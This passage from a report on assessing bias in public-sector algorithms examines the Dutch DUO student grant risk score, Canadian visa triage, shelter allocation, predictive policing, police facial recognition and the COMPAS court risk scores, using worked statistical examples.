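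Age also deserved a closer look, because the tool fast-tracked about 38% of applicants aged 18 to 20 but only 28% of those aged 30 to 32, a larger gap than between women and men. IRCC saw no strong link with age because it again compared the make-up of the bins. It attributes differences by citizenship to international agreements and admission rules, "not to the model itself". Applicants face the same delay whether the agreements, the rules or the model cause it.

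### Ranking people for scarce services

The Canadian tool determines who gets faster service. When a system determines who gets a service at all, the result for combined groups also depends on how much of the service is available. Moon and Guha (2026) show this in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, using a mathematical model of two ways to allocate places.

Under hierarchical prioritisation, an agency ranks categories of people and serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. If too few places remain for everyone in a category, each person in it has an equal chance of getting one. Under weighted prioritisation, each category receives a fixed share of the places. Moon and Guha assume that officials treat everyone in a category alike, so any gap between subgroups comes from how the subgroups are spread across the categories.

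Suppose 80 people in families and 200 single adults need housing in a city. Half of the migrant women are in families, while all the disabled men are single. The ranked system puts families first, and the weighted one reserves 70% of places for them. The table shows each subgroup's chance of getting a place.

| Places | System | Migrant women | Disabled men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
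| 100 | Ranked | 55% | 10% | 45 points | 5.5 |
| 100 | Weighted | 51.3% | 15% | 36.3 points | 3.4 |
| 40 | Ranked | 25% | 0% | 25 points | Undefined |
| 40 | Weighted | 20.5% | 6% | 14.5 points | 3.4 |

With 100 places, the ranked system houses all 80 people in families and has 20 places left for the 200 single adults. With 40 places, it houses half of the people in families and no single adults. Disabled men no longer have any chance of a place, but the difference between the two subgroups falls from 45 points to 25, which may look like progress.

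Just above that point, a small change in the budget changes the ratio a lot. With 81 places, migrant women are about 100 times as likely as disabled men to get one. With 90 places, they are 10.5 times as likely, though the difference between the two groups' chances has fallen by only about two percentage points. Moon and Guha call such disparities "explosive". They compare groups by the logarithm of the ratio, so that being twice as likely and being half as likely count as gaps of equal size in opposite directions.

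Moon and Guha also apply the model to shelter data collected in a large North American city in October 2024. If the city ranked families first and housed only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. The difference is about one percentage point, but they calculate that refugees' chances would be 26% higher than other people's. With 70% of the weight on families, that advantage would fall to 13%. They argue that officials may find the small difference acceptable, while people competing for housing notice their relative chances.

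The shelter example only partly supports the paper's larger claim. Both refugees and other people include families, the top category, so as long as only families get places, the ratio stays constant however few places there are. The extreme ratios arise when a subgroup is almost absent from the top category. Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily, and they compare refugees with everyone else but do not examine people with several disadvantages. The model also does not show that weighting is better, since reserving places for single adults means turning away some families who may need help more urgently.

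An assessor should report both the ratio and the difference between groups' selection rates at several budget levels, because one can fall while the other rises. On the French agency's projections, for example, checking the top 5% of households by score instead of the top 1% would reduce the ratio of lone parents' selection rate to that of other households from about five to three and a half, but increase the difference from 2.5 percentage points to nearly nine.

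### What subgroup tables leave out

Mirsch and colleagues object that even a perfect set of subgroup rates would miss much of what intersectionality means. The idea grew out of Black women's activism against racism, sexism and poverty, and concerns how institutions produce these disadvantages together. A table of subgroup rates uses "Black" and "woman" as fixed labels and compares how the system treats each combination. It does not show why some people need the service more, who wrote the rules or who benefits from them.

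Equal error rates can also hide unequal harm. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends payments to 2% of every group for a month. A claimant with savings may only be annoyed, while a disabled lone mother with none may lose her home. The usual fairness measures would count these as the same error. Mirsch and colleagues also point out that assessors tend to study groups they have good data on, so they can miss disadvantage in groups with poor records.

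These critics want to keep measurement, and Crenshaw's cases show why it is needed. The five women at General Motors needed the company's hiring record, and Moore lost partly because the court would not let her use broader statistics. When officials dismiss individual complaints, a count can prove that a harm is widespread. The critics' objection is strongest against agencies that equalise the rates and then declare the system just.

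Mirsch and colleagues propose ten principles, which include mapping power, questioning the categories in the data and considering whether to use the system at all. They admit that the principles are often complex and costly to apply, and call for feasibility studies and practical cases. Nobody yet knows how much more harm an agency would find with these principles than with a good table and a set of interviews.

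### Mapping how a harm arises

A harm map records what happens to a person at each stage of a system. In a presentation for the DIVERSIFAIR project, Georgieva (2025) argues that such work is needed because harms arise where technical systems meet existing differences in power, and then spread through courts, policies and everyday life. An assessor who starts with a list of known risks and their probabilities may overlook harms that nobody has recorded.

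The steps below combine Mirsch and colleagues' advice with DIVERSIFAIR's questions for policymakers. The example is an invented system that scores disability claimants and gives those it selects ten days to answer an online request for documents.

1. **Choose whose experience to follow.** The assessors ask local groups which claimants the agency's records describe badly. They start with a deaf migrant woman in a remote village, although the agency has few cases like hers, and ask her which parts of her situation matter most.

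2. **Trace the decisions behind the system.** They find out who asked for the score, what problem it should solve and who chose the data. Perhaps managers set the ten-day limit to meet a savings target, and nobody considered how long it takes to get a letter from a hospital.

3. **Go through each stage.** The assessors open the request on an old phone, try to upload a document and call the helpline. At every stage they note what the agency takes for granted, such as a good connection, fluent reading or the ability to hear.

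4. **Mark where disadvantages combine.** A hearing claimant could telephone for an explanation, and a deaf claimant in the city could visit the office with an interpreter. The woman in the village can do neither in time. The agency suspends her payments because she missed the deadline, and her records show only a failure to reply.

5. **Look at who has no difficulty.** A claimant with a scanner, a family doctor nearby and a relative who understands official letters may reply in an hour. This comparison shows which resources the process requires, and it stops the agency from treating that claimant as the normal case.

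6. **Check the account.** The assessors compare it with complaints, appeal files and interviews with staff. Frontline officials may know of an informal extension that some claimants receive and others never hear about.

7. **Decide what to do.** DIVERSIFAIR asks policymakers whether AI is the best tool for the problem, who benefits, who is most at risk and how people can contest errors. It then asks for a "Go or No-Go" decision. The agency might extend the deadline, offer help in sign language, or drop the score and improve the original claim form.

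In this example the woman would lose her income even if the score were equally accurate for every group, because the harm comes from the deadline and the helpline. So a bias test of the model would not detect it. The map also gives the agency a remedy that doesn't require recording anyone's ethnicity.

Mapping has its own weaknesses. Assessors may choose a striking but very rare case, or talk only to people who already belong to an organised group. They may also misunderstand lives very different from their own, and interviews take time that unpaid participants may not have. One detailed account cannot show how many people the agency has harmed.

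But the assessor can use a good map to decide what to count. Here the agency could compare missed deadlines across four groups instead of 500, dividing claimants by whether they need an interpreter and whether they live near or far from an office. If 100 of its 5,000 cases fall in the group with both disadvantages, a missed-deadline rate of 20% in that group will have a margin of error of about eight points instead of 25, which is small enough to reveal a large gap.

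## How can neutral criteria sort people by class, race and place?

A neutral criterion sorts people by class, race or place if it relies on a trait that is more common in some groups than in others. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), scored more than 350,000 students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The score used no information about ethnicity. Yet in 2014 DUO selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits about six times as often as students of Dutch origin.

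The Netherlands pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while living at home. DUO used the scores to help decide whose address to check.

### The scoring rule

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) give the full rule in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

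The points for distance and age range from 5 to 120. A student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as their parents gets 120, and one aged 25 or over who lives more than 50 km from their parents gets 5. The adjustment adds at most 30 points, depending on how old the student was when they registered at their own address and on mismatches between official records. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk and 80 or more as very high risk.

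In the table, a student aged 21 or 22 who lives between 5 and 10 km from their parents earns 55 points, with no adjustment.

| Type of education | Factor | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3 and 4 | 1.1 | 61 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Medium |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Medium |

The education factor sorts students by class. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), Dutch people with a vocational education are at a disadvantage in income, health and life expectancy. The score's designers chose the criteria using their "experiences" and "common sense".

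### A distance rule in numbers

Suppose two groups of 1,000 students receive the grant, and 5% of each group misuse it. Students who live near their parents make up 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. These students are no more likely than the rest to misuse the grant.

A rule that flags everyone who lives near their parents will flag 400 students in the first group and 200 in the second. Of these, 380 in the first group and 190 in the second are honest. The false positive rate is therefore 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, although both groups are equally honest.

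The rule also distorts the agency's records. If inspectors detect all the misuse among the students they visit, they will find 20 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, although each group has 50. An official who trusted these records would conclude that the first group cheats twice as often. Police records can mislead in the same way.

Now suppose that distance does predict misuse, with a rate of 10% among students who live near their parents and 2% among the others. The rule catches 40 of the 52 cases in the first group and 20 of the 36 in the second, so it is now useful. But it still flags 38% of honest students in the first group and 19% in the second. Making a criterion more accurate does not remove the extra burden on honest people who meet it.

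DUO's actual criteria followed this pattern. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of grant recipients, but over 40% of those who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% of those who lived more than 50 km away. They made up 63% of students at the two lowest vocational levels and 13% of university students. They were also older on average, and older students received fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

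### From the score to the front door

DUO staff made the final choice of whom to check, working through a list for each region in order of score. Their instructions excluded student houses and care institutions. Staff also considered how much floor space each resident had, whether the student was registered with relatives and, for a second time, how far away the parents lived.

These instructions could favour some students over others. Amnesty International cites research showing that students from racialised groups have difficulty getting rooms in houses where existing tenants choose who moves in. These students would therefore benefit less from an exemption for student houses. Living with a grandmother or uncle may also be more common in some communities, though Amnesty International has only anecdotal evidence for this.

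Contractors then visited the address unannounced and sometimes questioned the neighbours. DUO only had to make it plausible that a student did not live there, and could then assume that the student lived with their parents. Mohammed Elazizi, a student of Dutch-Moroccan background, had moved in with an uncle to help care for his grandmother. Contractors visited four times during the day, when Elazizi was often out at an internship or driving a taxi. Three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80. A court upheld the repayment but ruled for Elazizi on the fine, which required stronger proof.

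Between 2012 and 2023 DUO selected almost 25,000 students for home visits under this process, and about 10,000 had to repay money or pay a fine. These figures come from Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the Dutch education minister to parliament.

### What the figures by origin show

Journalists reported in June 2023 that nearly all the students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. The minister stopped the risk-based checks that month. DUO had no data on students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for group totals on more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit commissioned by DUO, analyses these totals in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In these figures, a student has a non-European migration background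 if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| Scored as high or very high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
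| Visited, misuse recorded | 1,240 | 86.3% | Not reported |

The manual stage widened the gap more than the score did, so a bias test of the score alone would have missed most of the disparity. Even among students with high risk scores, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European migration background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that the instructions may be responsible, but it did not investigate the cause.

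In 2019, by contrast, students with a non-European migration background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score (0.9 times as likely). This was because DUO did not know where many of their parents lived, which is common for refugees, and gave these students a score of zero. Among students whose distance from their parents was known, about 48% of those with a non-European migration background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. Staff still selected students with a non-European migration background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

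Algorithm Audit concludes that the data cannot show whether misuse was more common among students with a non-European migration background, because the selection was skewed and the random samples were too small. The 2014 figures imply that DUO recorded misuse after about 60% of visits to these students and 16% of visits to others. This difference appears to favour DUO, because if staff had been checking these students on weaker grounds, their visits would be expected to find less misuse. But the recorded cases include students like Elazizi, whom DUO penalised on thin evidence.

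Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by origin, education, age and distance, but not by sex, so the figures also cannot show whether young women from migrant families had a different experience from young men in those families.

In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination. That October a court in Overijssel refused to admit evidence from a home visit because discriminatory selection had led to the visit (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The government then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks. In April 2026 it also accepted liability for damages. It plans to offer €500 to students who only had a visit and €2,000 plus interest to those who also had to pay.

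Some of this money will go to students who really did live with their parents. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), a member of parliament objects that compensation is for people wrongly accused of fraud. The ministry replies that all the decisions rested on unlawfully obtained evidence.

### Finding bias without data on ethnicity

Most agencies cannot easily get figures like those from Statistics Netherlands, so Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested a tool for finding unequal treatment without data on ethnicity. They call this unsupervised bias detection.

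The user first chooses what to compare, in this case whether a student received a high-risk score. The tool starts with all students in one cluster and splits it in two by grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It then tries to split the cluster in which the high-risk results vary most. It keeps a split only if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than before. The researchers built the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%, because a tool that searches for gaps will find some by chance.

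The researchers excluded students with an unknown distance, which left 214,599 for 2014. The tool found three clusters. The researchers used the national statistics only afterwards, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
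| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters match the groups that the analysis by origin had identified, which is encouraging, but this was an easy test. The tool sorted students by the same three traits that DUO's rule used to score them, so it was bound to find large differences in scores. The scoring table already showed that vocational students living near their parents would do badly. The tool should be more useful for a complex model whose workings are hard to read.

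The tool also cannot show who is in a cluster. Without the national statistics, the researchers would have known that half of the third cluster was high risk, but not that about 41% had a non-European migration background. Because clusters have a minimum size, the tool can miss small groups. This test also did not cover the manual selection, where most of the disparity arose. Holstege and colleagues say the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination and offer it as a starting point for experts, who would still have to examine whether there was a justification.

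### Place as a variable

DUO's rule measured the distance between postcodes, so it took territory into account even though it did not score individual neighbourhoods. Other systems use the postcode itself, which is a strong proxy for income and race where rich and poor people, or different ethnic groups, live apart.

The results also depend on where officials draw boundaries. Suppose a town has four areas with equal numbers of households. An agency checks 20% of households in the two poor hillside areas and 4% in the two wealthier valley areas. If one district contains both hillside areas and the other both valley areas, the district rates are 20% and 4%. If each district combines a hillside area with a valley area, both rates are 12%, which hides the inequality. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An assessor can guard against it by repeating the comparison with different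 boundaries.

A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to assume that what is true of an area is true of the individuals in it. Even if overpayments are more common in a poor district, the overpaid households may be its better-off self-employed residents, whose incomes vary from month to month. The consultancy PwC had to risk this mistake when it investigated DUO, because it had no data on individual students' origins. It found that students from neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background were more likely to get a home visit. The students selected there might still have been mainly of Dutch origin, and only the later figures from Statistics Netherlands ruled this out.

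Some places barely appear in the data. Homes in informal settlements often have no official address, a rural postcode can cover a huge area, and Canada's census has not fully counted some First Nations reserves. The consequences depend on the system. Refugees in the Netherlands got a score of zero because their addresses were missing, which probably spared some of them a visit. People missing from the data would probably get less from a system that allocates clinics or school buses.

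Better maps would not solve everything, because territory can mean more than a location. The Brazilian geographer Milton Santos wrote of "used territory", which includes the people who live and work on the land and their sense of belonging to it. In *Territories of Difference* (2008), the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar describes Black communities on Colombia's Pacific coast for whom territory includes rivers, forests and a shared way of life. Lorena Cabnal, a Maya-Xinka feminist from Guatemala, treats the defence of Indigenous land and of women's bodies as one struggle.

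An assessor applying these ideas would ask residents how they use a place before choosing a variable to represent it. For people who travel by river, the distance to a benefits office may matter less than the cost of boat fuel. A family may also live across several houses, so a rule requiring each person to have one address would misdescribe them. DUO's staff made a similar assumption when they treated living with relatives or near one's parents as a reason for suspicion.

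### SyRI and the choice of neighbourhood

Another Dutch system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), let public bodies link records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debt to look for signs of fraud. The government kept the risk model secret. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods, so the system did not check residents of wealthier areas who had identical records.

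Civil rights groups challenged the system, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI legislation breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people's private lives in Article 8. The law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, largely because people could not find out how the system worked or check its results.

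The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It said that using the system only in certain neighbourhoods was not necessarily unlawful, but it saw a risk that the system would unintentionally make links based on bias about poverty or migration. The government did not appeal. Because the ruling rested on privacy and secrecy, it did not settle when an agency may use a criterion that correlates with class or race, and DUO kept using its score for another three years.

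### When is a correlated criterion justified?

Almost any useful criterion correlates with some protected characteristic, so banning every criterion that does would leave agencies with only random checks. European law, like French law, instead requires the criterion to be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. For differences in treatment based on race, the European Court of Human Rights also requires "very weighty reasons", and Amnesty International argues that governments can almost never meet this test.

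DUO's best argument is that its risk-based process finds misuse more efficiently. Random checks found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014, while the risk-based process found it in 38.9%. At those rates, finding 1,000 cases would take about 27,800 random visits, nearly 26,800 of them unjustified because the students had done nothing wrong. The risk-based process would take about 2,570 visits, around 1,570 of them unjustified. Even students with a non-European migration background would receive fewer unjustified visits in total, roughly 700 instead of 5,900, although they would receive a much larger share of them.

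That is a serious argument for targeting, but it gives little support to these criteria. The 38.9% reflects the whole process, including the manual selection, and depends on what DUO recorded as misuse. The random samples from 2014 and 2017 did not provide enough evidence to link misuse to type of education or age. Distance was linked to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, and apparently only among students in higher education. DUO therefore gave vocational students higher scores for 11 years without good evidence that they cheated more. It also never evaluated how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

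The lack of evidence matters for class as well as race. The Dutch government apologised for the effect on students with a migration background but has not acknowledged discrimination by socio-economic status. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act does not cover that ground, though the constitution prohibits discrimination on any ground. The European court does not usually apply its strictest test to class, so a class criterion would be easier for an agency to defend. But the education factor would be hard to justify even under the ordinary test, because a criterion that does not predict misuse is not an appropriate way to find it.

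A criterion must also be necessary, and DUO had a less intrusive option. In a recent pilot, it asked randomly chosen students to send proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract, and a large share did so. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) describes plans to make such requests a regular step before any home visit, starting in the 2026/27 academic year. Fewer honest students would then receive home visits, whichever criteria DUO used to choose whom to contact.

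The ministry also wants a new risk model that is effective and does not discriminate, but says it does not have enough clean data to validate one. DUO has used random checks since June 2023. They produce cleaner data, but by late 2024 only 0.54% of these checks had led DUO to withdraw the grant. At that rate, DUO would need about 37,000 checks to find 200 cases of misuse, and would still have to divide those 200 by education, distance and origin.

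## What must be assessed in policing and the courts?

An assessment of a police or court algorithm has to cover the records it learns from, the errors it makes for different groups, and what officers or judges do with the result. A mistake can mean that someone loses their liberty or, if the system is meant to protect victims, their life. The records are unusually hard to trust because many of them depend on where police choose to patrol and whom they choose to stop.

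### How patrols shape crime records

Place-based prediction systems rank areas by recorded crime, and police send more patrols to the highest-ranked areas. Officers on patrol record the offences they find there, and the system uses these new records in its next ranking.

Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. Because of past patrols, the records show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. The police send all ten of their patrols to the first district, and each patrol discovers five offences a month. After one month the records show 110 offences against 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 73%. After another month it is 80%. Every recorded offence was real, but the records show a growing difference between two districts with equal crime.

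If the police divided the patrols in proportion to the records, they would send six to the first district and four to the second. They would find 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second, so the first district's share would stay at 60%. The error would not grow, but the police would never learn that the districts were equal.

Reports from residents weaken this feedback. If residents of each district also reported 20 offences a month, and all the patrols still went to the first district, its share would level off at about 78% instead of approaching 100%. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proves with a mathematical model that residents' reports can reduce runaway feedback but not remove it. It proposes changing the system's input data so that offences that police discover count for less in places where police were already likely to be.

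Crime reports are also biased, because people who distrust the police may not call them. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. It predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims rarely reported crime, whatever the true crime rate. Biased data can therefore lead to too little protection in some districts as well as too many patrols in others.

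### From Oakland to national crime maps

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and disproportionately towards low-income households.

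In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Its forecasts for those places then rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest of the city.

The survey estimates are based on where people live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. But the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* says the feedback would occur even if these estimates were wrong. Drug crime is an extreme case, however, because police discover most of it themselves, while burglary victims usually call the police.

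The Markup (2021), a US news organisation, later analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 cities and counties. The areas with the most predictions had a higher proportion of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. In 27 of the 38 jurisdictions, low-income households were also concentrated in these areas. The Markup examined 46 majority-white areas more closely and found that in 78% of them, the predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

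The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not show how much of this pattern reflected real differences in crime. It also found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data. PredPol's founders had worked out a version with smaller racial disparities, but the company's chief executive said that using it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

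That defence depends on accurate predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. The police had not patrolled the predicted locations, so patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology firm, acquired many of its assets, according to Sankin (2023).

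Governments are still pursuing the method. In August 2025, the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime-prediction map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that may combine data from police, councils and social services. Twenty-seven police forces already use a simpler map to identify knife crime hotspots to within 0.1 square kilometres and direct patrols, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (April 2026).

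Police chiefs told Computer Weekly that the public would expect them to concentrate resources where people report the most crime. This is a reasonable defence for offences that victims report, but for knife crime it depends on whether the map includes knife possession. Police usually learn of stabbings without a patrol, but they find many illegally carried knives by searching people, so a map that includes possession partly shows where they search.

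An assessor also has to compare a prediction system with what police would otherwise do. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. They compared PredPol's method with hotspot maps, which show where crime has been densest. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police allocation in five. Feedback affected the hotspot maps as well as PredPol's method.

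When using records of all crime types, some of the systems gradually sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's method increased bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. But on one of their racial measures, a hotspot map based on the last month's crime changed fastest in most settings. The simulation also assumed that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes, so it could not show what happens when trust in the police differs by neighbourhood. An assessment in another city would need its own simulation.

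### The Bridges judgment

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people it was not looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who had been near the cameras twice, challenged the scheme in court.

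A lower court found no breach of the public sector equality duty, because nothing had suggested that the software might discriminate when the police trial of it began. The Court of Appeal reversed this in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), holding that the force had a duty to make reasonable enquiries about race and sex bias and had not done so. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, so an authority can breach the duty by failing to check a system even if it turns out to be fair.

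The court also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it assumed that the scheme did not infringe the right to private life, and that the rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. It rejected Bridges's argument that the scheme was disproportionate, because it considered the benefits potentially great and the effect on him minor. Considering only the effect on one man leaves out the combined effect on a neighbourhood that police scan every week.

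### The British test results

In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published tests of different software. Police use it to compare images of unknown suspects, often from security cameras, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often the software found the right person and how often it suggested a wrong one.

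The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the police set a threshold below which it returns no match. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of searches that returned a candidate when the person searched for was not in the database.

| Group | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | Correct match found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
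| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 5.5% for all Black people and 3.8% for all women. Reporting only these two figures would hide the fact that the rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for anyone but missed more true matches, especially for Black men.

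Sixty of the test's 401 volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% figure has a margin of error of about five points. Most of the photographs were of better quality than typical security camera images. The ranking of the groups is informative, but the exact rates may not apply to police work.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, not the unknown person in the search image. The harm therefore also depends on whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. The laboratory calculated that if the search images had the same mix of people as recent arrests, Black women would be 1% of those searched for but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. These figures assume that the database has equal numbers from each group, which is unlikely to be true of the real one.

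According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs had known about the bias in their facial recognition technology since September 2024. They raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Losing those matches hampers investigations, although some of them would have been wrong.

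The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But its *Summary* (2025) states that the police setting finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, this rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85. This suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

The Home Office replies that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that nobody treats a match as evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The Home Office has bought new software that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias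 only days before publication, and complained about this in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The police looked for bias here, as *Bridges* required, but the equality duty does not automatically require a force to keep the fairer threshold. An assessment should record who may change the threshold and require a new bias test whenever they do.

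### Arrests and cameras in Brazil

Brazilian police use live facial recognition to find people with arrest warrants. São Paulo's system, Smart Sampa, had helped police capture 2,202 fugitives and find 107 missing people by October 2025, according to Lima and Junquilho's *Discriminação algorítmica em segurança pública*. These totals do not measure how many other people police stopped by mistake.

Lima and Junquilho describe four mistaken identifications, at least three of which involved Black people. In Rio de Janeiro, a system misidentified a Black civil servant who was attending a conference on racial equality. In Salvador, a Black man spent 26 days in jail after a system reported 95% similarity between him and a robbery suspect. A similarity score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. If a camera scans a million faces, even a very rare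 resemblance will occur many times.

The best-known figures on race are from 2019, when the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian research network, counted 151 arrests made through facial recognition. Black people accounted for 90.5% of the 42 cases in which race was known. This figure shows who bore the consequences of the early systems, but it does not measure bias in the software, because the sample is small and many of the arrests were in Bahia, where most residents are Black.

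Camera placement can produce unequal arrests even if the software makes no errors. Suppose 500 people with warrants live in each of two districts. If cameras cover more of the first district and find 40% of them there but only 10% in the second, police will arrest 200 people in the first and 50 in the second. An assessor would need a map of the cameras, the number of scans in each district and the race and sex of everyone stopped, including people the police release. Lima and Junquilho found too little transparency about the federal justice ministry's algorithms to identify and correct bias. They propose that the ministry disclose a minimum set of facts about each algorithm.

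Britain's knife crime plan now sends live facial recognition cameras to hotspots on crime maps. If police records overstate crime in a district, its residents will have their faces scanned more often. Separate assessments of the maps and the cameras could miss this combined effect.

### Risk scores in court

US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain people before trial, how to sentence them and when to release them. The best-known system is COMPAS, which scores defendants from one to ten on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among those not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

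The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. About six in ten of those rated medium or high risk were rearrested, whether they were Black or white. Both sides had their figures right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two results occur together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

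- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who are not rearrested but whom the system flags.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who are rearrested.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are rearrested.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the system did not flag.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

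| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged, so that 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, and the system misses the same share of future arrests in each. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged. The gap arises because the groups have different rearrest rates. As long as those rates differ, better programming cannot remove the gap and keep the other two measures equal unless it makes the predictions perfect.

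A court could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 17% by raising the threshold for that group. But if a flag is to remain 60% reliable, the system would then miss 74% of future arrests in that group instead of 40%. Alternatively, the system could keep the false negative rate at 40% and flag fewer people who would not be arrested. A flag would then be 78% reliable in the first group and 60% in the second, so a judge could not read it the same way for both.

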